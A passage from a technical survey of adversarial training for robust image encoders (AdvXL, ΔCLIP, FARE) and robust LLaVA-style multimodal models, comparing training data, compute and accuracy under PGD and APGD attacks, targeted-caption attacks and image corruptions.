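The ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the ℓ1 attack limits the sum of its absolute changes. Both let an attacker change a few pixels heavily, which the ℓ∞ limit prevents. The best earlier scores against them were 56.2% and 33.8% respectively, from a different model. AdvXL's large gains here suggest that its robustness extends beyond the one attack used in training.

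The larger AdvXL model took about 12 times as much compute to train as Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout training would have raised this to about 250 times. The project's code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), provides both final models for download.

On ImageNet, TeCoA⁴ reached 44.3% accuracy under a similar attack at 4/255, 15 points below Swin-L, which had used no web data either. But Swin-L had trained for 300 passes through ImageNet (384 million image views), while TeCoA⁴ had been fine-tuned for two. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but short training probably explains part of the weakness of fine-tuned encoders.

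Wang and colleagues also varied the network size, the data and the training length. The attack in this table is 20-step PGD, so the figures are somewhat higher than they would be under AutoAttack.

| Network | Data besides ImageNet | Views in the cheap stage | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
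| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with 13 million images in 19,000 classes. DataComp-1B is a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, like LAION-400M but larger.

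Only one comparison in the table changes just the data. Adding ImageNet-21K to the training of ViT-L/16, with the number of views unchanged, raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Tripling the number of views in the low-compute stage then added 2.2 points. Switching to LAION-400M added another 3.9 points, but the length of training also changed.

Wang and colleagues concluded that rich and diverse data are pivotal, and reported that longer training on ImageNet alone brought diminishing gains in early experiments. The results suggest that varied data help a little directly and rather more by making long training worthwhile. Larger networks also benefit from varied data. ViT-H/14 was only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L/16 when both were trained only on ImageNet, but 2.2 points more robust after the longer training with ImageNet-21K.

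All of these tests use ImageNet pictures, so they can't show whether the robustness extends to other datasets. Malik and colleagues examined this in 2026 by training a linear map from the features of several robust classifiers to CLIP's image embeddings, which let them use CLIP's text embeddings for zero-shot classification. Under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, the AdvXL encoders kept strong zero-shot performance across a range of datasets, while classifiers adversarially trained only on ImageNet transferred poorly. This result fits the view that web data make robustness more general, although the AdvXL encoders were also larger than the others and the attack was weak.

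### How ΔCLIP learns

Unlike AdvXL's final models, ΔCLIP never trains on ImageNet's labels, so it remains a zero-shot model like CLIP. It uses the same adversarial contrastive loss. PGD perturbs the images in a batch to raise the loss, and training then updates the image encoder to lower it. ΔCLIP's image encoder learns from perturbed images from the start, whereas AdvFLYP begins with a pretrained CLIP.

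The web captions matter because they name things that ImageNet's class list leaves out, such as makes of car. For example, one picture in a batch might be captioned "used Audi coupé for sale" and another "BMW coupé, 2012". An attack that moves the Audi's embedding towards the BMW caption raises the loss, and the training update moves the embedding back. Over billions of image views, such comparisons can cover many distinctions that nobody listed in advance.

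The text encoder stays frozen here too, which gives the perturbed images fixed targets. Wang and colleagues first trained it on clean data with the same schedule so that those targets would be meaningful.

The training images came from DataComp-1B. Half of the captions were the originals from the web, which are often short or only loosely related to the picture. The other half came from Recap-DataComp-1B, for which a multimodal language model wrote new descriptions of the same pictures.

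They also added a captioning loss from an earlier model called CoCa. A text decoder reads the image features and predicts the caption one token at a time:

$$L_{\text{cap}}=-\sum_t\log p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x\big)$$

The contrastive loss only requires an embedding that can pick the right caption out of a batch. If only one picture in the batch contains a dog, the encoder can succeed by recognising the dog and ignoring its collar and the bench behind it. A captioning loss, which requires predicting every word of the caption, rewards the encoder for keeping such details. Wang and colleagues report that adding this loss improved both clean and robust performance in early experiments, but they give no figures. Their printed objective contains only the contrastive loss, so it is unclear whether the training attack also targets the captioning loss.

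### Three stages and their cost

The training follows AdvXL in starting with small images and weak attacks. The last column is an estimate based on one forward and backward pass for each PGD step and one for the update. It assumes that the compute per pass is proportional to the number of patches, which is 64, 256 and 576 in the three stages.

| Picture size | PGD steps | Radius | Image views | Share of compute |
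|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
| 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

The final image size matches the one LLaVA-1.5 uses. Training with this size and four PGD steps for all views would have taken about nine times as much compute.

ΔCLIP was trained on 5.76 billion perturbed images in total, about 2,250 times as many as the roughly 2.6 million in FARE's two passes through ImageNet. The difference in compute is smaller because FARE uses ten PGD steps on images of 224 by 224 pixels. ΔCLIP needed an estimated 260 times as many passes per patch as FARE. Its network, ViT-H/14, also has about twice as many parameters as FARE's ViT-L/14, which raises the compute ratio to roughly 500.

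Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP, which means ΔCLIP's adversarial training took about as much compute as the original CLIP's training. This is surprising given the attacks and the larger network, but ΔCLIP used fewer than half as many image views and kept most of the images small. Training an ordinary CLIP on the same schedule to produce the text encoder would add a little over a quarter to ΔCLIP's compute.

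The training took Wang and colleagues about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. A company that trains its own encoders could afford this, but most university groups would need donated computing time, which this project also received.

ΔCLIP is harder than FARE to add to existing multimodal models because its loss does not tie its embeddings to those of OpenAI's encoder, which these models were trained to use. A developer can replace both of CLIP's encoders with ΔCLIP's, but has to retrain a multimodal model such as LLaVA to use its image encoder.

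### Zero-shot results at 4/255

Wang and colleagues used the same 100-step APGD test as the FARE experiments but sampled different images, which is why FARE⁴ scores 35.4% on ImageNet in this table and 33.3% in the FARE experiments. The CLIP column shows the ViT-L/14 version for 336×336-pixel images, and all figures are percentages. The average covers 14 datasets, including some that the table omits.

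| Dataset | CLIP, clean | FARE⁴, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA⁴, attacked | FARE⁴, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 23.7 | 46.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1 | 80.2 | 91.3 | 41.9 | 40.7 | 81.5 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
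| Aircraft models | 33.3 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| Flower species | 78.2 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| Pet breeds | 93.6 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| Satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 61.4 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Average without ImageNet | 73.2 | 55.4 | 70.9 | 23.8 | 22.9 | 54.2 |

Under attack, ΔCLIP keeps about three quarters of its correct answers on average, compared with about two fifths for FARE⁴. Its accuracy under attack on ImageNet is 60.0%, roughly equal to the 59.6% of the best classifier before AdvXL, which was trained on ImageNet's labels for 300 epochs. This is a strong result for a zero-shot model, although ΔCLIP was tested on fewer images and with a slightly weaker set of attacks.

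The gains are largest on fine distinctions between similar things, where fine-tuned encoders had been weakest. An attack makes FARE⁴ misclassify four fifths of the cars it would otherwise get right, but lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by only 3.7 points. Flowers and aircraft show the same pattern. DataComp-1B probably contains many examples that name the exact model of a car, because advertisements and articles on the web often do.

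ΔCLIP loses more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, dropping from 95.1% to 68.0%. CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging them to 336 by 336 adds no information, but it lets the attacker change 338,688 colour values instead of 3,072, which may make it easier to cause misclassifications.

ΔCLIP's clear failure is on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in ten classes. Under attack, it classifies 5.0% of the images correctly, which is worse than FARE⁴, TeCoA⁴ and the 10% expected from random guessing. Its clean accuracy of 37.8% is better than theirs but far below CLIP's. A lack of satellite images on the web probably isn't the whole reason, because OpenCLIP, trained normally on LAION-400M, reaches 62.3% clean accuracy. Land types seen from above often differ by slight variations in colour and texture, and adversarial training may suppress these features.

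ΔCLIP also matches clean images with captions better than CLIP does. On COCO, it scores 49.2% at finding the image for a caption and 68.4% at finding the caption for an image, compared with 37.1% and 58.0% for CLIP and 34.2% and 45.9% for FARE⁴. The descriptions written by a language model may have helped, since they resemble COCO's captions more than typical web text does. Wang and colleagues did not test this task under attack.

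### What else differs between ΔCLIP and FARE

The gap in robustness is far too large to be chance, but pretraining is not the only difference between the two encoders.

| | FARE⁴ | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
| Picture size | 224 × 224 | 336 × 336 |
| Start of adversarial training | OpenAI's finished CLIP | untrained image encoder |
| Pictures | ImageNet, 1.28 million | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion |
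| Texts | none | web and generated captions |
| Perturbed image views | 2.6 million | 5.76 billion |
| Largest training radius | 4/255 | 8/255 |

Training data explains part of the difference in clean accuracy. OpenCLIP is the same size as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and was trained without adversarial training, yet it scores 89.6% on Stanford Cars, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model. ΔCLIP's 91.7% is therefore not unusual for a model trained on public web data, while FARE, which fine-tunes OpenAI's model, started from a lower accuracy on this dataset.

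On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP scores 46.1%, far below the 70.8% of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but close to OpenCLIP's 46.5%. OpenAI's lead seems to come from its private training data, which Wang and colleagues also note tend to favour its model on this dataset. On ObjectNet, ΔCLIP beats OpenCLIP by 63.3% to 59.9%. The two comparisons with OpenCLIP support the overfitting hypothesis, since they suggest that adversarial training on broad enough data need not ruin accuracy on unusual photographs.

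Network size probably matters less. In Wang and colleagues' AdvXL experiments, moving from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points, while ΔCLIP leads FARE⁴ by 24.6 points on ImageNet and 75.3 on cars. But the AdvXL experiments measured accuracy on ImageNet after training on its labels, and size could have a larger effect on zero-shot robustness.

The effect of larger images is harder to judge. Their extra detail should help distinguish car models, but they also let the attacker change more than twice as many colour values. For OpenAI's CLIP, the larger size raises clean accuracy by only about one point on both ImageNet and cars. ΔCLIP's final training at 8/255 may also have given it a safety margin at 4/255 that FARE⁴ lacks.

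Malik and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by putting a ViT-L/14 encoder from AdvXL's web pretraining, without the later ImageNet stage, into LLaVA. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, its average caption score was 41.6, compared with 13.0 for their FARE⁴ encoder of the same size, retrained for larger images. Differences in network or image size can't explain that gap. But the training data still differed, and Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA around the AdvXL encoder while describing FARE as a plug-in.

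Wang and colleagues compare ΔCLIP's clean accuracy with that of ordinary models that have smaller networks and different training data. A comparison with an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same images and captions would best show how adversarial pretraining affects clean accuracy, but they don't report one. Such a model would probably score higher than the ones they used, so their claim that robustness reduces clean accuracy little or not at all remains unproven.

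### What a matched test would hold fixed

A matched test would use one network, one picture size, one collection of captioned pictures and one training radius. It would start with an ordinary CLIP trained on that collection, which would also serve as the missing clean baseline. Researchers could then train four robust encoders and attack them all on the same test pictures:

- **Short FARE on ImageNet:** the usual 2.6 million image views.
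- **Short FARE on web pictures:** the same number of views, drawn from the web collection. Any gain over the ImageNet version would come from broader data.
- **Long FARE on web pictures:** billions of views instead of millions. Any further gain would come from longer adversarial training.
- **ΔCLIP's method on the same web pictures:** as much compute as the long FARE run. A difference between these two would show whether it is better to learn robustness from captions from the start or to add it to a finished encoder.

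The TRAG and AdvFLYP experiments suggest that web images alone do little for a short fine-tuning run, so the large gap between ΔCLIP and FARE probably also depends on the length of adversarial training. Each long run would take hundreds of times as much compute as FARE.

A partial test using existing models would take less compute. Wang, Xie and colleagues released the large model as *delta_clip_h14_336* (2025) and also a smaller ΔCLIP, *delta_clip_l14_224* (2025), whose name indicates the same network and image size as FARE. *Double Visual Defense* gives results only for the large model. Attacking the smaller model and FARE⁴ on the same images would remove the differences in network and image size, but not those in data, captions and training radius.

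## 2025–2026: training multimodal language models around robust encoders

A developer using ΔCLIP in LLaVA has to retrain the connecting layer and the language model on the encoder's output, but the encoder then no longer has to resemble OpenAI's CLIP.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA around ΔCLIP, and *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used encoders from AdvXL, the earlier project that made adversarial training on web data practical. Malik and colleagues published a fuller study in June 2026. All of these models withstood attacks far better than a LLaVA with FARE's encoder. Both groups also adversarially trained the multimodal model itself, which mostly brought smaller gains and failed when the encoder was ordinary CLIP.

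### From plug-in to retraining

The recipe has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. The developer chooses a robust encoder.
2. The connecting layer learns from captioned pictures to turn the new patch vectors into inputs that the language model can use.
3. The connecting layer and the language model learn together from questions and answers about pictures. This stage is called instruction tuning.
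4. If the developer wants more robustness, PGD perturbs the pictures during step 3. This is adversarial instruction tuning.

Steps 2 and 3 are LLaVA's ordinary training, so a robust encoder adds little work for someone building a new model. Someone with an already trained model has to repeat both steps, which FARE was designed to avoid.

Write x for the picture, p for the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the correct answer and θ for the weights in training. Ordinary instruction tuning minimises

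$$L(\theta;x,p,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,p\big)$$

and adversarial instruction tuning minimises the same loss on the worst permitted version of the picture:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;x+\delta,p,y)\Big]$$

Suppose the picture shows a cat asleep on a sofa, the question is what the cat is doing, and the answer is "sleeping". PGD runs through the whole model and searches for the perturbation that makes "sleeping" least likely. The update then makes "sleeping" more likely for the perturbed picture. Unlike FARE, which penalises any change to the embedding, this loss penalises only changes that affect the answer.

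To save compute, both groups trained the language model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. Wang and colleagues made three models. ΔLLaVA relies on ΔCLIP alone. Δ²LLaVA⁴ adds adversarial instruction tuning with three PGD steps at 4/255, and Δ²LLaVA⁸ uses five steps at 8/255. Training Δ²LLaVA⁸ took about a day and a half on 32 graphics cards, far less than training ΔCLIP, which took a week on a large cluster.

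### Captions and questions with ΔLLaVA

The table gives CIDEr for COCO and Flickr30k and accuracy in per cent for the other two datasets. Each cell shows the result on clean images, then under attack at 4/255 and at 8/255. The attack follows the multi-stage procedure of the FARE experiments.

| Model | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 78.8 / 2.3 / 1.1 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
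| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 62.6 / 30.0 / 16.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 | 26.2 / 10.2 / 4.2 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 62.2 / 44.6 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 29.8 / 17.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 78.0 / 63.3 / 47.2 | 73.8 / 64.9 / 43.9 | 43.3 / 31.1 / 19.4 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 66.0 / 57.0 / 45.0 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 32.4 / 22.5 |

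Under attack at 4/255, ΔLLaVA scores 100.1 on COCO, which is 83% of its clean score. FARE⁴ scores 52.8, or 49% of its clean score. On TextVQA, ΔLLaVA answers more questions correctly under attack than FARE⁴ does on clean images.

The encoder accounts for most of this improvement. Adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 adds another 4.3 points on COCO and 5.3 on VQAv2 under attack at the same radius, but lowers most clean-image scores by a few points. Tuning at 8/255 is harder to recommend. Δ²LLaVA⁸ gains 11.3 points over ΔLLaVA on VQAv2 at 8/255, but it loses 11.5 points on clean COCO images and produces worse captions than ΔLLaVA at 4/255.

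FARE⁴ scored 40.9 on COCO at 4/255 in Schlarmann and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues attacked a different random sample of images, and the clean scores also differ, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. The 47-point gap between ΔLLaVA and FARE⁴ is far larger than these differences, but the encoders also differ in size and image resolution, as they did in the comparison of ΔCLIP and FARE for classification.

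### Forcing a chosen text at larger radii

FARE⁴ had already blocked nearly every attempt to make LLaVA output a chosen text at radius 4/255, so Wang and colleagues also tried larger radii. They attacked each model with six target texts on ten pictures each, using 5,000 steps of APGD. People judged whether the attack had succeeded. The last row gives the CIDEr score of the answers, which measures how well they still described the picture.

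| | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA⁴ | Δ²LLaVA⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 4/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success at 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Success at 16/255 | 100% | 26.7% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| CIDEr at 16/255 | 0.7 | 21.9 | 8.0 | 18.3 | 41.2 | 37.0 |

At 16/255, the robust encoder alone gives little protection against targeted attacks, which succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts on ΔLLaVA and 39 of 60 on FARE⁴, a difference that could be due to chance. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 cut this to two of 60, so it helps far more against large targeted attacks than against small untargeted ones. Attacks on the resulting model, Δ²LLaVA⁸, rarely produced the attacker's chosen text but still made the captions worse, with the CIDEr score falling from 107.8 at 4/255 to 37.0 at 16/255.

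TeCoA⁴ did better than ΔLLaVA at 16/255, which is surprising because TeCoA⁴ is an older and generally weaker encoder. Wang and colleagues suggest that a LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ relies less on the image, which makes it harder to steer but also less useful. This model's CIDEr score of 65.2 at 4/255, against 121.1 for ΔLLaVA, is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it directly.

Some attacks on the tuned models, such as those on Δ²LLaVA at 16/255, added visible parts of the target text to the picture, although the attack's objective does not require letters. A user could notice this text, so these attacks are less stealthy than those on ordinary CLIP. They also exploit the model's ability to read text in pictures, which it needs. Wang and colleagues propose training on pictures with misleading text as a further defence, but have not tried it.

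Robustness at 4/255 is a poor guide to robustness at 8/255, where results for FARE⁴ vary a good deal. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues attacked it using 10,000 steps and three target texts, with 25 pictures for each text, and succeeded in 12% of attempts. None succeeded against their LLaVA with AdvXL's largest encoder. In 2026, Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ for larger pictures and reported that most attacks on it at 8/255 succeeded. The higher rates could be due to the extra steps or to the larger picture, which gives the attacker more colour values to change.

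As in the FARE experiments, some attacks that counted as failures still changed the caption. Wang and colleagues perturbed a picture of a parked motorcycle at 8/255 to try to make the models output "Sell your stocks". LLaVA with FARE⁴ instead described "a Sellwood sign" by the road, while their tuned model still described the motorcycle.

### Predicting which encoders will work

Training a LLaVA around every available robust encoder would take a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues looked for a cheaper test in 2025, and it became a central part of their later study. The test measures how well a simple map can turn a robust encoder's output into CLIP's. With $\phi_r$ for the robust encoder, $\phi_c$ for CLIP's image encoder and $W$ for a matrix, training minimises

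$$L_{\text{align}}(W)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

over batches of B pictures. The 2025 version used the squared distance in place of the cosine. Both encoders stay frozen, so only the matrix learns. The mapped output $W\phi_r(x)$ then serves for zero-shot classification under a weak attack, as the previous section described.

A poor result can have two causes. The robust encoder may have discarded something that CLIP's embedding contains, such as the difference between two breeds of dog, and no matrix can bring it back. Or the information may survive only as small variations in the output. The matrix then has to enlarge them, and it enlarges the attacker's changes along with them. For a clean picture x and a perturbed one z,

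$$\|W\phi_r(z)-W\phi_r(x)\|\le\|W\|\,\|\phi_r(z)-\phi_r(x)\|$$

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. If an attack moves the output by 1 and ‖W‖ is 2, the mapped output moves by at most 2. If ‖W‖ has to be 20, it could move by as much as 20. An encoder can therefore be a robust ImageNet classifier and lose its robustness once someone uses it for something else.

In the 2025 experiments, AdvXL's two large encoders kept between 40% and 85% accuracy under attack across six datasets. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet stayed below 60% on all of them. In the later LLaVA experiments, AdvXL's encoders also did far better than a robust ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet.

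This is weak evidence that the test predicts LLaVA results. In the 2026 study, only three encoders have LLaVA results to check the ranking against, and the two that did well were also much larger and trained on far more data. Picking the encoder with the most adversarial training would have led to the same choice. The two encoders that did best in LLaVA are missing from the published alignment comparison. The test looks useful for ruling out unsuitable encoders, but nobody has shown that it can distinguish between two good ones.

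### A stronger attack changes the ranking

In 2026 Malik and colleagues attacked each LLaVA model in two ways, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The single attack ran APGD for 100 steps against one reference caption or answer, and the second attack was APGD-Ensemble. The table gives the average CIDEr score over two captioning datasets and the average accuracy, in per cent, over four question-answering datasets. All FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ results are for versions retrained on 336 × 336 pixel images.

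| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack | Captions, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, single attack | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE⁴ ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
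| Robust ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | web, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | web, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.2 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| AdvXL ViT-L/14 | web only | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

FARE⁴ has a caption score of 39.0 under the single attack but only 13.0 under the ensemble. The single attack also hides differences between encoders. On questions, FARE⁴ and AdvXL's ViT-H/14 score almost the same under the single attack, at 25.9% and 25.8%, but under the ensemble FARE⁴ drops to 14.2% and the AdvXL encoder only to 21.3%.

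The web-trained ViT-L/14 is the best robust encoder in the table. It is the same size as ordinary CLIP's encoder and scores only about four points lower on captioning clean images.

AdvXL's ViT-H/14 works better in LLaVA without its final ImageNet training stage. The web-only version averages 100.0 on clean captions and 44.2 under the ensemble, compared with 82.9 and 32.9 for the version also trained on ImageNet. The gap is larger on clean TextVQA, where they score 42.3% and 21.0%. Learning to sort images into 1,000 classes probably removes details that LLaVA needs but classification doesn't require, such as writing.

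Malik and colleagues conclude that the critical factor is adversarial pretraining on images and text together, and that scale without text is not enough. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, because their example of training without text is a small network trained on ImageNet, which lacks scale as well as captions. The study doesn't include the right comparison, an encoder adversarially trained on billions of uncaptioned images.

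### Adversarial tuning fails on ordinary CLIP

Both groups tried to make LLaVA robust through adversarial instruction tuning with ordinary CLIP, which would have removed the need for a robust encoder, but both failed. Wang and colleagues report only "a completely crashed model" and give no figures. Malik and colleagues give full results for training with three PGD steps at 4/255. The web encoder in this table is AdvXL's ViT-L/14.

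| Encoder and tuning | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack at 8/255 | Captions, ensemble at 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, ensemble at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, adversarial | 54.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 36.5 | about 0 |
| Web encoder, ordinary | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Web encoder, adversarial | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

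With CLIP, adversarial tuning nearly halved the clean caption score and made the model no more robust. Malik and colleagues report the tuned model's average caption score under the ensemble attack as zero. The scores for the two datasets, 1.26 and 0.38, average about 0.8, but the difference has no practical importance.

They attribute the failure to CLIP's fragile features, arguing that training on such features destabilises the link between pictures and language. This is plausible because CLIP's encoder stayed frozen in these runs, so only the connecting layer and the language model could learn. An attack at 4/255 can make CLIP's output for a picture of a horse look like its output for a giraffe. The model is then trained to answer "horse" for that output and "giraffe" for the nearly identical output from a real giraffe. The later parts of the model cannot learn to do both, so the easiest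 way to lower the loss is to rely less on the picture and more on the wording of the question.

The results fit this account. Scores on clean images fell by 45% for captioning, where the prompt gives no clue to what the picture shows, but by only 33% for question answering, where the question often hints at the answer.

Adversarial training through a language model can start from ordinary CLIP, provided that the encoder is trained enough. AdPO made CLIP's encoder more robust by training it through a small language model's answers. Malik and colleagues call robust visual features a strict prerequisite for adversarial training of a multimodal model, but the two failures don't support so strong a claim. Their own runs froze the encoder, and the recipe of Wang and colleagues trains it at only a twentieth of the normal learning rate.

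With the web encoder, adversarial tuning helps a little. Under the ensemble, it raises the captioning score by 1.9 points, which could be chance, and the question-answering score by 4.3 points, which probably isn't. It lowers the clean scores by 4.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. The number of attack steps in training hardly affects captioning, where one, three and five steps gave scores of 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7. For question answering, one step gave 27.3% and three gave 30.2%. Also perturbing the images in the earlier captioning stage brought no clear benefit.

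### Whether to update the encoder

The two groups treat the robust encoder differently during adversarial tuning. LLaVA's usual recipe freezes it, but Wang and colleagues trained it at a twentieth of the base learning rate. Their tuned models were more robust than ΔLLaVA at 8/255 on all four datasets.

Malik and colleagues tried both freezing and training the encoder, using AdvXL's web-trained ViT-L/14. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, caption scores averaged 43.5 with the encoder frozen. Training the encoder lowered the average to 35.1, below the 41.6 of the model without any adversarial tuning, although captions for clean images improved slightly. They concluded that the encoder's robustness has to be preserved, and that only the connecting layer and the language model should be trained at this stage.

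The findings may be compatible. Updating the encoder at a twentieth of the learning rate is close to freezing it, and Malik and colleagues mention no such reduction in their runs. They also tuned with perturbations of 4/255, whereas Δ²LLaVA⁸ was tuned at 8/255 with five steps. In their results, updating the encoder lowered the caption score only from 81.2 to 79.4 under the single attack at 4/255, and the largest drops appeared at 8/255. A short run with a fairly weak attack could easily undo some of what the encoder had learned about larger perturbations from billions of perturbed pictures.

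Wang and colleagues don't report a version of Δ²LLaVA with a frozen encoder, so their results show that updating the encoder slowly does no serious harm, but not that it helps. On present evidence, freezing the encoder is the safer choice, and it also takes less memory and compute.

### Clean pictures, image damage and second encoders

On clean pictures, LLaVA makes fewer mistakes with a web-trained robust encoder than with FARE⁴. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, Wang and colleagues measured mean F1 scores of 85.9 with ordinary CLIP, 84.8 for ΔLLaVA and 77.8 with FARE⁴. They suggest that FARE⁴ may score lower partly because its pictures are 224 pixels wide instead of 336. But picture size explains little of the gap, because FARE⁴ still scored only 77.1 when Malik and colleagues retrained it at 336 pixels. Their web-trained encoder scored 83.4, or 84.8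 after adversarial tuning.

Robustness to adversarial attacks doesn't extend to every kind of image corruption. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues applied 15 common corruptions to COCO images at five levels of severity. The table shows how much the caption score fell between the mildest and most severe levels for four of these corruptions.

| Damage | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXL ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
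| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 28% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 2% |

The AdvXL encoder is more robust than CLIP to noise and compression, which change each colour value slightly, much as an ℓ∞ attack does. It is far less robust to fog and low contrast, which shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of an image, because adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small differences. A developer whose cameras must work in bad weather would have to weigh this weakness against the protection from attacks.

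Some multimodal models use two image encoders to capture more detail, but a robust encoder cannot protect a sharper, more fragile one. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with AdvXL's robust ViT-g/14 and ordinary CLIP side by side. On clean COCO images, the pair scored 125.9, compared with 110.4 for the robust encoder alone. Under a single APGD attack at 4/255, the pair scored 18.1 and the robust encoder alone scored 93.2. Pairing the robust encoder with FARE⁴ gave 64.8 under attack, close to FARE⁴'s own 61.1. The attacker only needs to mislead the weaker encoder, and the language model cannot identify which encoder's output is reliable.

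Attacks prepared on ordinary CLIP hardly affected AdvXL's encoder, as had been true of FARE's. Malik and colleagues made adversarial COCO images at 8/255 using a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, whose score fell to 2.0. A LLaVA with AdvXL's ViT-g/14 and the same language model scored 109.8 on the same images.

### Does compatibility with CLIP limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues argued in 2025 that methods such as FARE are convenient but have two drawbacks. These methods train the encoder only briefly, to keep it close to CLIP, and the language model never adapts to the changed features. In 2026 Malik and colleagues made the stronger claim that the need to stay close to CLIP "fundamentally limits achievable robustness". They took the gap between FARE⁴'s 13.0 and their own encoder's 41.6 as evidence of this limit.

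In principle, compatibility with CLIP need not limit robustness. If any two pictures in a collection differ by more than 2ε in at least one colour value, no altered picture can lie within ε of two originals. An encoder could then give every permitted version of a picture the embedding that CLIP gives the original, which would make it perfectly robust while matching CLIP exactly on the clean pictures. At ε = 8/255, two pictures must differ by more than 16 levels in at least one colour value, and practically any two photographs do. If compatibility does limit robustness, it must be because such an encoder is hard to learn, for example because CLIP's embeddings depend on fine details that a robust network can't use safely.

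That is possible, but the published comparisons can't show it, because the encoders also differ in other ways. FARE⁴ was trained on about 2.6 million perturbed image views from ImageNet, while AdvXL's encoders were trained on hundreds of times as many, from far more varied web data. The 2026 study matched the encoders' size and image resolution, but not their training data or compute.

Several results suggest that data and compute matter more:

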